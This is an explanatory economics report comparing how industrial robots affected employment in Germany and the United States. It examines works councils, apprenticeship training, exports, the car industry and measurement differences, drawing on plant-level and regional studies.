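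For each of these workers, Findeisen and colleagues looked for a similar worker at a plant that had never used robots. The two workers had to match on sex, industry, broad occupational group, full-time or part-time status, whether they were German or foreign, and whether their plant had a works council. From the workers who qualified, the researchers chose the closest match on a score that combined pay, experience, plant size and the plant's general pay level. The final sample had 17,721 workers in 718 plants.

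They compared each pair from four years before the robot arrived to three years after. The effect of having a council is the difference between two differences:

council effect = (A₁ − C₁) − (A₀ − C₀).

Here A is the change in an outcome for workers at plants that adopted robots, and C is the change for the workers matched to them. The subscript is 1 for plants with a council and 0 for plants without one.

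Suppose that, among plants with a council, 91 percent of workers at those that adopted robots are still there after three years, compared with 87 percent of their matches. Among plants without a council, the figure is 88 percent for both groups. The council effect is then (91 − 87) − (88 − 88) = 4 percentage points. Plants with councils may keep their workers longer even without robots, but this would raise A₁ and C₁ equally and leave the result unchanged.

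### Who kept their jobs and pay

The actual estimate was also about 4 percentage points, and all of it came from higher retention in plants with councils. This is a considerable change, since about 12 percent of all production workers left their plant within three years. It amounts to about 15 more working days a year at the original plant. The effect was similar for routine and non-routine workers.

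Most of the workers whom councils helped to stay would probably have found another job. In plants without a council, robots lowered the share of workers with a job anywhere by only about 1 percentage point after three years, compared with no change in plants with one. But Findeisen and colleagues counted anyone who worked at least one day in the year as employed, so this measure misses most periods of unemployment.

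In plants without a council, robots lowered the share of workers aged 55 to 60 who had any job by about 3 percentage points. Councils affected whether workers stayed at their plant only slightly more for older workers than for younger ones. But younger workers who left usually found new jobs, while older workers often did not, so having a council raised older workers' chance of being employed by about 2 points. That is a large difference, since only about 2.5 percent of older workers were out of work three years after adoption. According to Findeisen and colleagues, early retirement does not explain the difference.

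Councils had no effect on the average pay of production workers who stayed at their plant, but those in simple manual jobs earned about 3.5 percent more with a council than without one. After robots arrived, their pay fell in plants without a council and stayed about the same in plants with one. The pattern was similar for older workers, though the estimate is less precise. Both results are consistent with councils using their say over pay groups to prevent demotions.

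In a later summary, Findeisen and colleagues add that councils limited the earnings gains of employees outside production. Councils therefore reduced inequality within plants partly by limiting the gains of those who would have benefited most from robots.

Robots did not noticeably change retention in plants without a works council, and total employment developed similarly in robot-adopting plants with and without one. *Technologisation*, a press release from ZEW, the institute where Schlenker works, goes further than this evidence by stating that the introduction of robots often comes with job cuts and that works councils prevent them.

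### Training existing workers instead of hiring

Among plants that adopted robots, those with works councils hired significantly fewer new workers around the time of adoption. Total employment was similar, so councils seem to have changed who got the jobs rather than how many there were. Incumbents who learned to run the robots filled jobs that might otherwise have gone to new hires. This finding is hard to reconcile with the regional comparison, in which entrants did better where unions were strong. The plant study is more direct evidence about councils, but it covers only a few years and can't show whether plants with councils also hired fewer young people in the long run.

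Findeisen and colleagues compared robot adopters with and without a works council to find out how plants managed with fewer new hires. They controlled for each plant's industry, size, age and share of highly qualified staff. The table shows how much higher training and productivity were in plants with a council, with standard errors in parentheses. Productivity is measured in log points, which are close to percent for small differences.

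| Difference between adopters with and without a council | 2 to 4 years before | Year before and year of adoption | 1 to 2 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers receiving training, percentage points | 4.9 (5.9) | 14.5 (5.4) | 7.0 (5.5) |
| Value added per worker, log points | 11 (16) | 15 (10) | 26 (9) |

The gap in training was widest just when the robots arrived, which suggests that plants with councils were preparing existing staff for new tasks. Low-skilled and high-skilled workers both received more training. The change was big for the low-skilled, only 18 percent of whom had received any training in a given year before adoption. Workers may also have been keener to learn, because someone who expects to keep their job has more reason to master a machine that only their own plant uses.

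Plants with and without a works council had about the same number of robots per worker, but the share of robots behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher in plants with a council. Findeisen and colleagues treat the fence as a sign of quality, because large, fast and productive robots usually need one. Robots that cost less than €50,000 were less common in plants with a council, but the difference was not statistically significant. The fence is an imperfect sign, because councils also have a say in workplace safety and might insist on fences that another plant would do without.

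After robots were adopted, productivity was about 30 percent (26 log points) higher in plants with a works council than in plants without one. But the plants with a council were probably more productive to begin with, and the estimates are too imprecise to show that the gap grew. The gap was 11 log points before adoption, and the increase to 26 is smaller than the standard error of the first figure alone. The widening of the training gap is uncertain for the same reason. Findeisen and colleagues describe all these differences between plants as patterns rather than causal effects.

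### Why councils matter less when workers are hard to replace

Works councils had a visible effect on retention only where employers could easily find new workers. Findeisen and colleagues calculated labor market tightness for each plant from the number of vacancies and job seekers in its region, giving more weight to the plant's most common occupations. In the quarter of plants with the slackest labor markets, councils clearly raised retention when robots arrived. In the other three quarters, retention was similar with and without a council. When they split the plants in half instead, the effect in the slacker half was weaker but still visible.

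Suppose a plant needs someone to run a new robot and no longer needs a welder. Retraining the welder costs €15,000. Dismissing the welder and hiring a technician costs €10,000 when many technicians are looking for work, and €25,000 when few are. A works council adds €8,000 to the cost of dismissal through compensation and delay.

| Cost of replacing the welder | Without a council | With a council |
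|---|---|---|
| Many technicians available | €10,000 | €18,000 |
| Few technicians available | €25,000 | €33,000 |

When technicians are plentiful, the plant without a council spends less by replacing the welder, while the plant with one spends less by retraining them. When technicians are scarce, both plants retrain the welder because replacing them would cost either plant more than €15,000. The council still makes dismissal more expensive, but this no longer changes the decision.

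If this explanation is correct, councils may have mattered more during the regional study's period, 1994 to 2014, because German unemployment was high for much of that time and many employers could have replaced their workers easily. The explanation also implies that a shortage of workers can protect existing employees as effectively as a council does, even in a country without councils.

### Did the councils cause the difference?

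Employees decide whether to elect a works council, so plants with councils may differ from others in ways that also affect how they treat workers. Plants with councils tend to be larger and more productive, and to pay better. Genz and colleagues point out that workers may even elect a council because they have heard that management plans to restructure.

The method used by Findeisen and colleagues removes differences between plants that are equally large with and without robots, but not differences in how plants automate. Well-managed plants may be more likely to have a council and also more likely to buy robots to expand production rather than to cut staff. If so, retention would rise more in plants with councils even if the councils did nothing. The gaps in training, robot type and productivity could result from having a council, as Findeisen and colleagues suggest, or reflect better management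 from the start.

Several checks make this less likely, though they can't rule it out. The results hardly change when Findeisen and colleagues allow large and small plants to follow different trends. When they account for plants that also invested in buildings or computers in the year the robots came, the council effect builds up more slowly but ends up larger, though less precisely estimated. Workers at adopting plants and the workers they were matched with had also followed similar paths before the robots arrived.

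The small number of plants is a bigger concern than the number of workers suggests. The survey included 215 new adopters, about 92 of which had a council. Workers at the same plant share its managers, orders and council, so a single decision can affect hundreds of them. But the standard errors allow only for links between the two workers in each matched pair, so they probably make the results look more certain than they are, as ordinary standard errors do in the regional studies. The finding on labor market tightness is especially fragile because it depends on a small part of this sample.

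These plants also differed from typical robot users. They had 3.5 robots on average, compared with 44 in plants that had used robots since 2014 or earlier, and more than a quarter were outside manufacturing. A medium-sized plant with its first few robots may have little reason to dismiss anyone, but a car plant that adds hundreds more could face a much harder choice about dismissals, though it is also more likely to have a strong works council.

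The timing also matters because German unemployment fell throughout 2015 to 2018, to its lowest level since reunification, and many manufacturers were expanding. Councils might make more difference in a recession, when employers want to cut jobs and can easily find new workers later. But a plant that has lost its customers can prove that it needs to dismiss people, and the council's objection may then only delay the dismissals. No one has yet followed robot adopters with and without councils through a recession.

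### Did strong labor representation slow automation?

If councils and unions discouraged firms from buying robots, they would have protected jobs partly by preventing automation, and workers might have missed out on the higher productivity that robots bring. In economic theory, councils and unions could make firms either less or more likely to buy robots.

High pay gives employers a reason to automate. In the car-frame example, the welders cost $40,000 a week. A factory would not buy robots that cost $42,000, but it would if a union raised the welders' pay by 10 percent, to $44,000. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that higher minimum wages increased robot adoption in the United States, which fits this argument. Employers may also want to depend less on workers who can strike. *The robots strike back?* (2026), an article on industrial action in Europe, cites claims in earlier research that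 employers use new technology to weaken their workers and make strikes less effective.

On the other hand, a firm may decide not to buy robots if it expects workers to claim the gains once it has paid for them. Suppose robots cost €1 million and would bring in €1.2 million. If the union can then secure €300,000 in higher pay, the firm gets back only €900,000 and is better off not investing. This risk should be smaller in Germany than where unions bargain with a single plant, because German pay agreements usually cover a whole industry and works councils are not allowed to strike.

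Councils can also make robots less profitable by raising the cost of dismissals. Findeisen and colleagues argue that this should discourage firms from buying robots that are only slightly cheaper than workers, the kind that Acemoglu and Restrepo consider most harmful to employment. Firms would still buy robots that raise productivity a lot, which could explain why adopters with councils are more productive. But if councils prevented the least profitable purchases, plants with councils should be less likely to adopt robots, and Findeisen and colleagues found no such difference. Either councils prevent few purchases or the survey has too few adopters to detect the effect.

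Genz and colleagues did find lower adoption, but of digital technology in general. They used the 2016 wave of the same survey, in which managers rated how well equipped their plant was compared with others in its industry. The question covered robots along with cloud services, online platforms, data analysis and networked factories.

Genz and colleagues found that plants with councils were less well equipped with digital technology than similar plants without them. In the unadjusted data, plants with councils were ahead, with only 11 percent not having considered digital technology at all, compared with 27 percent of plants without a council. But large plants are more likely both to have councils and to use new technology, so the researchers weighted the plants without councils to resemble the others, on average, in size, industry, workforce and other characteristics.

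The result was different in plants where many employees did physically demanding work, such as lifting heavy parts or working in awkward positions. Among these plants, those with a council tended to have more digital equipment. Genz and colleagues had expected this because councils have a duty to protect workers' health, and machines can take over the most strenuous tasks.

The two studies may disagree because works councils have different reasons to accept robots than other digital technology. Industrial robots often do heavy or dangerous work, so a council has a reason to welcome them even if they threaten some jobs. Much other digital technology does little to reduce physical strain but records what each employee does, and a council can delay monitoring equipment until management agrees to limits on its use. A council might therefore support a welding robot but resist software that times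 the welders. However, both studies compare plants that chose to have a council with plants that did not, so the plants may differ in other ways. Managers' opinions of their equipment are also a rough measure of what they have installed.

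## Did apprenticeship training make adjustment easier?

Apprenticeship probably made it easier for German factory workers to take on new tasks, but it did not reliably protect their pay. When the national curriculum for an occupation changed, young people trained under the new version earned more, while older colleagues with the old skills earned less. No study measures how much of the gap between Germany and the United States is due to apprenticeship.

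### How an apprenticeship could help

A German apprentice learns a whole occupation instead of one job on the line. A machine operator who can read technical drawings, measure parts and find faults already has some of the skills needed to program or maintain a robot, and so has less to learn than a worker who has only ever loaded one press. Grollmann (2026), a professor of vocational education, describes how the occupation of industrial mechanic came to include automation, software and data while machining, assembly and maintenance remained its core.

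Computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following a program, give an idea of what apprenticeship-trained workers can do. Like industrial robots, which are counted separately, these tools took over manual work, and someone had to program them. *The Shelf Life of Incumbent Workers during Accelerating Technological Change* (Janssen and Mohrenweiser, 2018) cites research from the 1990s which found that 66 percent of German firms gave this new work to their own staff, compared with about 8 percent of French or British firms. Most firms in countries without a comparable apprenticeship system paid outside specialists to do it.

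The nationally recognized certificate should also help people who lose their job find another in the same occupation. But it makes leaving voluntarily easier too, so it can't by itself explain why robots made incumbent German workers stay longer at their plants.

### Do employers keep the workers they train?

Employers may also want to keep workers whose training they paid for. Apprentices initially cost a firm more than they bring in, so the firm gets its money back only if enough of them stay. In 2024, German firms kept a record 79 percent of apprentices who completed their training, according to a government reply to a parliamentary inquiry reported in heise online's *Federal Government*.

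This argument is weaker for a welder who finished training fifteen years ago. The money for that training is spent whether or not the welder stays, and the firm has probably recovered it already. But the old apprenticeship can still make retraining the welder cheaper than hiring a replacement when the firm installs a robot. Someone who knows the trade and the plant might learn to run the robot in a few months, while a new apprentice needs about three years.

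The 79 percent figure covers all sectors and measures only the step from training to a first regular job, so it is weak evidence of what firms do when they automate. It also reflects a shortage of skilled workers. The government warned that a long slump could lead firms to offer fewer training places.

### How training keeps up with technology

Employers, unions or the federal institute for vocational training can propose a new curriculum for an occupation. It usually takes effect about a year and a half later, and every firm that trains people for that occupation must follow it. *Expertise at Work* (Salomons, vom Baur and Zierahn-Weilage, 2025) compares the wording of 756 of these curricula from 1971 to 2021 with the wording of important American patents from 20 to 25 years earlier.

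Apprenticeship curricula changed more often in occupations more exposed to new digital technology. An average of 3.8 percent of curricula changed each year, and an increase of one standard deviation in exposure to digital patents raised the chance of a change by about a third. In 1992, for example, apprentices in process control electronics had to learn to join parts with screws, nuts and washers. The 2003 curriculum for the same occupation, which had been renamed, required them to install operating systems and connect computers to networks.

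Training also became much less routine. Salomons and colleagues scored each curriculum by how closely its text resembled descriptions of routine and non-routine tasks. They then divided the change in the average apprentice's score into two parts:

ΔR = Σⱼ w̄ⱼΔRⱼ + Σⱼ R̄ⱼΔwⱼ.

Here Rⱼ is the routine score of occupation j, wⱼ is its share of apprentices, and a bar means the average of the first and last years. The first sum measures changes in what each occupation teaches, and the second measures changes in which occupations young people choose. Between 1976 and 2021, the average score fell by 0.95 standard deviations, with changes in content accounting for 0.63 and changes in choices for 0.32. *The Supply of Expertise* (vom Baur, Salomons and Zierahn-Weilage, 2024), another version of the study, attributes the change in content mainly to new social, digital and problem-solving skills, and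 less to the removal of old ones.

Training curricula still change slowly. The average curriculum lasted 15.3 years before its next update, and even among those most exposed to digital technology, about 40 percent had not changed after 15 years. More importantly, a new curriculum applies only to new apprentices. A machine operator who trained in 1985 and first worked with a robot in 2000 would have learned the trade under the old curriculum. Revised curricula therefore cannot directly explain why incumbent workers in Germany kept their jobs when robots arrived.

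### What new workers gained

Salomons and colleagues estimated how updating a curriculum affected pay by studying 365 updates in western Germany. For each update, they compared the pay of people who began training up to five years before it with the pay of people who began up to five years after. To remove general wage growth, they subtracted the change in pay over the same years in occupations whose curriculum stayed the same.

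Workers trained under the new curricula earned up to 3.3 percent more over their first five years after training, or roughly €2.30 a day at the average wage of about €70. The gain exceeded 5 percent in the occupations most exposed to digital technology. These workers were also up to 2.9 percentage points less likely to leave the occupation they had trained for, which 34 percent of workers did on average. The kind of people who entered the occupation did not change noticeably, so better recruits are unlikely to explain the result.

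The gain did not appear until the third group of apprentices trained under the new curriculum. Salomons and colleagues suggest that firms took time to put the changes into practice, in some cases because they had a grace period, though only 7 percent of updates included one. Rising demand for the occupation could produce a similar delay, but the estimates hardly change when the researchers control for the occupation's exposure to new technology.

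Accounting for each person's employer removes about two-thirds of the gain. New workers benefited mostly by getting jobs at better-paying firms. If those firms had limited openings, part of the gain came at the expense of other workers.

### What workers with older skills lost

Older workers in the same occupations did fall behind in pay. Salomons and colleagues followed people who had worked full time in an occupation for at least five years when its curriculum changed. The table shows how their daily pay had changed five years later, relative to similar workers in occupations whose curriculum had not changed.

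| Age when the new curriculum began | Change in daily pay |
|---|---|
| 24–34 | No significant change |
| 35–44 | −2.2% |
| 45–54 | −3.3% |
| 55–65 | −9.7% |

These workers did not spend fewer days in employment, but more of them moved to lower-paying firms. The loss for the oldest group falls to 7.5 percent when the researchers control for the occupation's exposure to new technology. Some of the loss may also come from shorter hours, because the records show daily pay and many older Germans work less before retirement.

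Young workers can lose too if the change is big enough. Until the late 1980s, German machining apprentices specialized in turning, milling or drilling on manual machines. A new curriculum in 1987 combined these trades and required at least eight weeks of programming on computer-controlled machines. The first workers with this training entered the labor market in 1991. Janssen and Mohrenweiser studied how their arrival affected 9,075 machinists who had qualified between 1984 and 1989, most of whom were still in their twenties. They compared these machinists with 10,846 mechanics who had trained at the same firms in the same years but did not need the new machines because they assembled parts.

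Before 1991, the two groups had almost the same pay. Afterward, the machinists' daily pay was about 3 percent lower on average, and the gap lasted until the data end in 2010. To add up the losses, Janssen and Mohrenweiser used the formula

total loss = Σₖ δₖ ÷ 1.05ᵏ⁻¹,

in which δₖ is the loss of annual earnings in year k, from 1 to 19. Dividing by 1.05 for each further year gives later losses less weight. The total came to about 70 percent of one year's pay, which is equivalent to losing 5.5 percent of the starting salary every year.

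Few of these machinists were out of work for long. Their chance of being unemployed at some point in a year rose by up to 2 percentage points soon after 1991, then returned to normal. But they became about 10 points less likely to remain in their original occupation. The drop was about 7 points even among those who stayed at the firm that had trained them. They were also about 5 points less likely to qualify as a technician or master craftsman, the usual route to becoming a foreman, and only 16 percent of them ever qualified.

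General trouble in the machining trade is an unlikely explanation, because machinists who qualified under the new curriculum earned as much as mechanics of the same age. The machinists' estimated loss was also similar when Janssen and Mohrenweiser compared them with mechanics from firms that did not train machinists. That comparison helps avoid overstating the loss if mechanics benefited when their firms became more productive.

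A broad apprenticeship made the machinists adaptable only to a degree. It helped them find other work, often at the same firm, but few seem to have caught up with people who had learned programming from the start. For the machinists, changing occupation was often a way of coping with skills that had lost value, so the moves to new occupations within the plant that Dauth and colleagues regard as upgrading may not all have been improvements.

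### Do workers keep learning after their apprenticeship?

Firms can make up for an outdated apprenticeship by retraining people. *Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers* (Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg, 2023) studied German firms that introduced new technology and reorganized their work. These firms reduced routine jobs relative to more abstract ones, but their routine workers were no more likely to lose employment than similar workers elsewhere and saw their pay grow about as fast. Many retrained and moved to more abstract jobs, but more of those aged 55 and over left the labor market for good.

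This is close to what we would expect if apprenticeships made adjustment easier, but nearly all the firms' skilled workers had served an apprenticeship, so the study can't show whether people without one would have found retraining harder. Works councils could also have contributed, since training rose most in plants that had a council when their first robots arrived.

The workers who most need retraining often receive the least. Heß, Janssen and Leber (2023) found in *The Effect of Automation Technology on Workers' Training Participation* that German workers in jobs that machines could largely take over were about 15 percentage points less likely than other workers to take part in training, and received less support for it from their employers. A firm has little reason to improve someone's skills in a job it expects to eliminate, and the worker may not know which other job to prepare for.

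An apprenticeship may even become a disadvantage with age. *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2017) compared the employment of people with vocational and general education in eleven countries. Those with vocational education were more likely to have a job when young, but less likely later in life. The pattern was strongest in countries with large apprenticeship systems, including Germany. The data cover people of different ages at one time, so differences between generations could explain some of the pattern. Early retirement from physically demanding jobs, which many people with vocational training hold, could also explain some of it. Still, the result is consistent with the losses of older workers after curriculum updates.

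### Did apprenticeship encourage firms to automate?

A supply of newly trained workers may lead firms to invest in new technology. Salomons and colleagues found that when the curriculum changed for one of a firm's main training occupations, the firm invested about 7 percent more than similar firms in the first year and 13 percent more in the second. The increase was concentrated in occupations with high exposure to digital technology. Part of it may be spending on equipment to teach the new skills.

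Lipowski, who now publishes as vom Baur, tested whether a shortage of apprentices has the opposite effect. In 2001, two eastern German states added a year of schooling for students preparing for university. Almost no one graduated from that track that year, so firms there had fewer applicants for apprenticeships but the same number of customers. According to Salomons and colleagues, firms responded to the shortage by investing less in technology. Lipowski attributes this to young trainees learning to use new technology more easily than existing staff.

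Evidence from Switzerland, which also trains many young people through apprenticeships, suggests the same. Salomons and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schultheiss and Backes-Gellner, which found that Swiss firms mentioned technology more often in job advertisements if they employed apprentices trained under new curricula in certain computer-intensive occupations. Job advertisements measure technology use only indirectly, since a firm can mention a technology without using it much.

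If the same is true of robots, apprenticeship helps explain why Germany had so many of them. It could also have made each robot less harmful to employment, because skilled staff can get more out of the same machine, and in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model the productivity effect is larger when a robot saves more money. Janssen and Mohrenweiser cite supporting evidence from an American study of computer-controlled machines. Firms that formally trained their workers cut setup and running time by about 50 percent more than firms that had comparable machines but gave no formal training. American firms could therefore get some of the same benefit without a national apprenticeship system, but each had to organize and pay for the training itself, and a competitor could then hire the worker away.

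### Young people turned from apprenticeships to universities

Robots also seem to have made apprenticeships less common among young workers. Dauth and colleagues compared the qualifications of workers aged 30 or under in 1994 and 2014. For each additional robot per 1,000 workers in a district, the share with a university degree rose by 0.11 percentage points relative to other districts, and the share with an apprenticeship fell by 0.09 points. Between districts at the 25th and 75th percentiles of robot exposure, each change differs by about 0.3 points. Both estimates are just significant at the 5 percent level, even with shift-share standard errors.

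Dauth and colleagues conclude that young people adapted by choosing more education. A school leaver who saw the local car plant hiring fewer production workers may have decided to study engineering. But the figures show who worked in a district, not what individual young people did after leaving school. If a car maker recruited engineers from other parts of Germany, the share of graduates would rise even if local school leavers made the same choices as before. Employers may also have offered fewer apprenticeships, leaving some young people with little choice.

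Di Giacomo and Lerch found that young Americans also got more education where robots spread, although few of them could have chosen an apprenticeship instead. Young people can thus adjust to robots in either system, and some in Germany did so by avoiding apprenticeships, which are supposed to make adjustment easier.

Others may have adjusted by choosing a different apprenticeship. The system covers office work, retail and information technology as well as factory occupations, so a young person who could not train as a machinist might have trained as an IT specialist. This could have helped German service firms fill new jobs in districts exposed to robots. Nobody has tested whether those districts gained more apprentices in service occupations.

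### Why apprenticeship's share of the gap is unknown

To measure how much apprenticeship helped, researchers would need to compare similar workers with and without it as robots arrived. They can't do this by comparing German regions, because the same system operates throughout the country. They can compare individual workers, but the results are hard to interpret. The earnings study by Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced the earnings of workers with an apprenticeship about as much as those of workers with no qualification, which suggests that the certificate gave little protection. But the estimates are imprecise, and even unqualified German workers had colleagues, supervisors and employers shaped by the apprenticeship system.

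Comparing countries has a different problem, which is that German workers had works councils, sector-wide pay agreements and protection against dismissal as well as apprenticeships. Training may have allowed the machinists whose skills became outdated in the 1990s to move to other jobs at the same firm, or the firm may have found them those jobs because it could not easily dismiss them. German law also makes it hard to cut a worker's pay but does not guarantee future raises, which fits the machinists' slow wage growth.

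A better test would follow American plants that set up German-style apprenticeships before buying robots, and similar plants that bought robots but offered no such training. Workers in both groups would have the same weak protection against dismissal, so a difference in how many stayed and moved to new tasks would be easier to attribute to training.

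## Do exports, cars or differences in measurement explain the gap instead?

Cars and exports probably explain part of the gap between the two countries. Robot making, outsourcing and differences in what the two studies count explain little of it. Without the car industry's robots, the gap in total employment shrinks from about seven jobs per robot to about four and a half, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. The German result may also reflect a favorable period, since in 2025 growth in other sectors no longer made up for the jobs lost in manufacturing.

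The evidence on works councils and unions concerns who kept factory jobs, while nearly all of the gap between the two countries is in other sectors. Protecting factory workers may have kept up spending in local shops, but it can't easily explain why German business services grew. So even if works councils were the only reason incumbents kept their jobs, they could have little to do with robots' near-zero effect on total employment in Germany.

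### Exports and imports

Trade with China and eastern Europe affected the two countries in opposite ways. Chinese imports lowered employment in the average American commuting zone by more than robots did. In the average German district, exports to China and 21 eastern European countries grew by about €960 more per worker than imports from them between 1994 and 2014. Dauth and colleagues estimate that each additional €1,000 of net exports per worker raised a district's employment by almost 0.4 percent, though the estimate is not quite significant at the 5 percent level.

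If the industries that bought robots also exported more, an export boom could have hidden harm that robots did in Germany. Both teams checked this by estimating the effect of robots with and without a control for trade. The American team added a control for routine jobs together with the one for trade. The German figures here differ from the main estimates because they leave out the control for computers.

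| Effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers | Without trade control | With trade control |
|---|---|---|
| German manufacturing employment, percent | −0.59 | −0.62 |
| German employment in other sectors, percent | +0.58 | +0.56 |
| American share of people with a job, points | −0.43 | −0.45 |

The estimates barely change after controlling for trade with China and eastern Europe, so that trade does not explain the gap. But the German control leaves out exports to the United States and western Europe, where German car makers sell many of their cars. If American demand for German cars grew for reasons unrelated to robots, car-making towns such as Ingolstadt would have gained jobs, and those gains would appear in the regression as an effect of robots.

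Robots could also have created jobs through exports. Dauth and colleagues note that robots may have lowered production costs and so raised demand for German goods, and that this effect should be stronger in industries with a larger market. The car-frame factory had to sell two-thirds more frames to restore all forty lost jobs. That is nearly impossible for a factory that already supplies most of its home market, but a factory with 5 percent of a world market would only need to reach 8.3 percent. The extra revenue would come from outside the region, and some of it would go to local service suppliers. Dauth and colleagues cite Helm (2019), who found that export growth in German regions also benefited other local industries.

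If exports worked in this way, they are part of the effect of robots rather than a separate explanation for the gap. But some of Germany's gain would then have been a loss for car makers elsewhere, so other countries could not all repeat it at once.

### The car industry

Nearly all of the German employment gain in services is associated with robots in car making. One more car-industry robot per 1,000 workers is associated with 0.71 percent more employment outside manufacturing, compared with 0.07 percent for one more robot in any other industry. Wages outside manufacturing were 0.10 percent higher with one more car robot per 1,000 workers and 0.06 percent lower with one more robot of another kind, though the second figure is well within the margin of error.

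The regional method can't separate the effect of car robots from the effects of anything else that happened in car towns. German car makers added over 100 robots per 1,000 workers, so a district with a tenth of its jobs in car making has at least ten more predicted robots per 1,000 workers than a district with none. The estimate of 0.71 therefore means that service employment grew about 7 percent more in the first district. The data show this difference, but attributing it to robots is an interpretation. A growing market for expensive cars, or a decision to buy more engineering work from contractors, would have produced the same estimate.

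Both teams estimated the effects of robots in the car industry separately from those of other robots, so we can calculate how much the car industry contributes to the gap. The table roughly converts their estimates into jobs per robot, assuming that the relationship between American and European exposure is the same for both kinds of robot.

| Total local jobs per additional robot | United States | Germany | Gap |
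|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in the car industry | −6.7 | +0.8 | 7.5 |
| Robots in other industries | −5.4 | −0.9 | 4.5 |

Outside the car industry, robots still did less harm in Germany than in the United States, but the German estimate changes from a small gain to a small loss. Excluding cars removes about a third of the gap between the two countries. The remaining gap of 4.5 jobs has a standard error of about 3, so the evidence that the countries differ is much weaker without cars.

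Robots outside car making brought almost no growth in German services, so the main thing left to explain is why German districts avoided the American losses in shops, construction and personal services. Job protection for factory workers more plausibly explains why those losses didn't occur than why business services would boom.

Another result raises doubts about whether robots caused the German factory losses. When Dauth and colleagues counted jobs in car making and other manufacturing separately, one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with a 0.58 percent fall in other manufacturing jobs, even though most of the robots were in car plants. Suppliers in plastics and metals may have automated along with the car makers. But car makers facing strong demand may also have hired workers away from neighboring factories, in which case robots were not the cause. The estimate for car making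 is too imprecise to help distinguish between these explanations, with a standard error of over 20 percentage points.

### Robot makers and outsourcing

Robot exports do not seem to explain the gap. Germany exports far more robots per worker than the United States, and making them might have created jobs that offset some of those lost to using robots. But those jobs would be in manufacturing, and German manufacturing employment fell where exposure to robots was high. Districts with a large robot maker also did not gain more jobs than others.

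Firms that install and program robots count as services, but they probably employ too few people to explain the gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo put the price of a robot at $44,000 to $88,000, and local services at two-thirds of the total cost. If the price covers the remaining third, an $88,000 robot requires $176,000 of services. At $50,000 a year per worker, that pays for three and a half years of work, or about 0.3 of a job over a robot's twelve-year life, compared with the estimated German gain of 2.0 jobs per robot. American regions with many robots also had more of these firms and still lost jobs.

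Outsourcing could explain much of the German pattern by sector, but not the gap in total employment, because it only moves jobs between sectors. In the extreme case, if all 1.7 factory jobs lost per robot had moved to contractors, each German robot would have displaced nobody and created 0.3 jobs, and the two countries' factories would differ much more than they appear to.

German firms outsourced more in this period, as Dauth and colleagues note, citing Goldschmidt and Schmieder (2017). Agency workers add to the measurement problem because German statistics count them under business services, the agency's industry, even if they work on an assembly line.

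If plants had transferred their existing cleaners and guards to contractors, more people would have moved from manufacturing to other sectors in the same district, but slightly fewer did. Plants could still have outsourced gradually, by replacing retiring cleaners with younger ones employed by contractors. In the records, this would look the same as the main finding about entrants, that young people start in services instead of factories. The social security records include occupations, so researchers could check whether the new service workers were mostly cleaners and guards or mostly programmers and engineers.

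### An aging workforce

Germany's workforce was aging faster than America's, which Acemoglu and Restrepo consider a major reason Germany bought robots earlier. Aging could also have made the robots less harmful to workers. If a welder retires and the plant can't find a successor, a robot that does the work displaces nobody. A plant with many workers near retirement can also shrink without dismissals.

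Differences in workers' ages across German districts are unlikely to have affected the results. Dauth and colleagues control for the share of workers aged 50 or over, which averaged 20 percent in 1994 and varied little between districts. But a regional comparison can't measure the effect of aging that all districts shared.

There are two reasons to doubt that this effect was large. First, German unemployment was high for much of the period, so most employers could find applicants. Second, a shortage of young people would have made it harder for service firms to grow, yet most of the estimated gain in service jobs went to people entering the labor market. Aging may explain why factories shrank with so little disruption, but it does not explain where the new jobs came from.

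### Wage restraint

Dustmann, Fitzenberger and colleagues argue in *From Sick Man of Europe to Economic Superstar* (2014) that Germany became more competitive from the mid-1990s because pay bargaining moved closer to the individual firm. Unions and works councils accepted lower pay growth, often in return for job guarantees, and labor costs rose more slowly than in neighboring countries. Low pay in domestic services also helped manufacturers, because they buy many of these services.

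A national trend like this could explain a difference between districts with many robots and districts with few only if it were stronger in the districts with many. But if service firms there had hired more people because pay was held down, service wages should have grown less than elsewhere. The estimates instead point to slightly higher wages along with more jobs, which suggests that demand for workers rose.

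Wage restraint could still have made each robot more beneficial. Between 1994 and 2014, pay outside manufacturing fell behind factory pay by about 10 percent in the average district. An expanding car maker could therefore buy cleaning, logistics or security services cheaply, and may have bought more of them. No one has tested this by comparing robots' effects in places with more and less wage restraint. If this is right, wage restraint does not really compete with the institutional explanation, because the same unions and works councils negotiated it.

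### Do the two studies measure the same thing?

The American and German studies use much the same method but differ in several details. Some of these differences could change whether robots appear to raise or lower total employment, while others affect only how large the effect appears.

| | United States | Germany | Could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1990–2007 | 1994–2014 | Sign |
| Robots per 1,000 workers at the start | about 0.4 | almost 2 | Sign |
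| Regions | 722 commuting zones | 402 districts | Sign, but only near zero |
| Jobs counted | Private-sector employees | Employees except civil servants, part-time jobs as half | Size |
| Workers per 100 people | about 60 | 28 | Size |
| Exposure formula | Rise in robots, minus industry growth | Rise in robots | Mostly size |

The exposure formula is more likely to affect the size of the estimates than their signs. If the American adjustment for industry growth lowered exposure by 30 percent in every German district, dividing the estimates by 0.7 would raise the loss from 1.7 to 2.4 factory jobs per robot and the net gain from 0.3 to 0.4. The signs could change only if the adjustment also altered which districts were most exposed.

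Including more types of jobs also makes little difference. When Dauth and colleagues added very low-paid part-time jobs, which the records did not cover in 1994, the positive effect on total employment fell from 0.07 percent to 0.03 percent. Adding civil servants and the self-employed to the employment share did not change their results.

The difference in outcome measures, if anything, makes the gap look too small. The main American estimate uses the share of people with a job, which misses jobs lost because the population shrank. The main German estimate uses the number of jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute about a quarter of the fall in the number of American jobs to population decline, so using the German measure would make the American loss about a third larger.

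The estimated effect of robots on total German employment can change sign depending on how regions are drawn. With 258 larger labor market areas instead of 402 districts, one more robot per 1,000 workers is associated with a 0.11 percent fall in employment, or a loss of roughly one job per robot. With 141 commuting zones, the estimate is positive again, at 0.07 percent. None of these estimates is distinguishable from zero, and all are far from the American loss of 6.5 jobs per robot.

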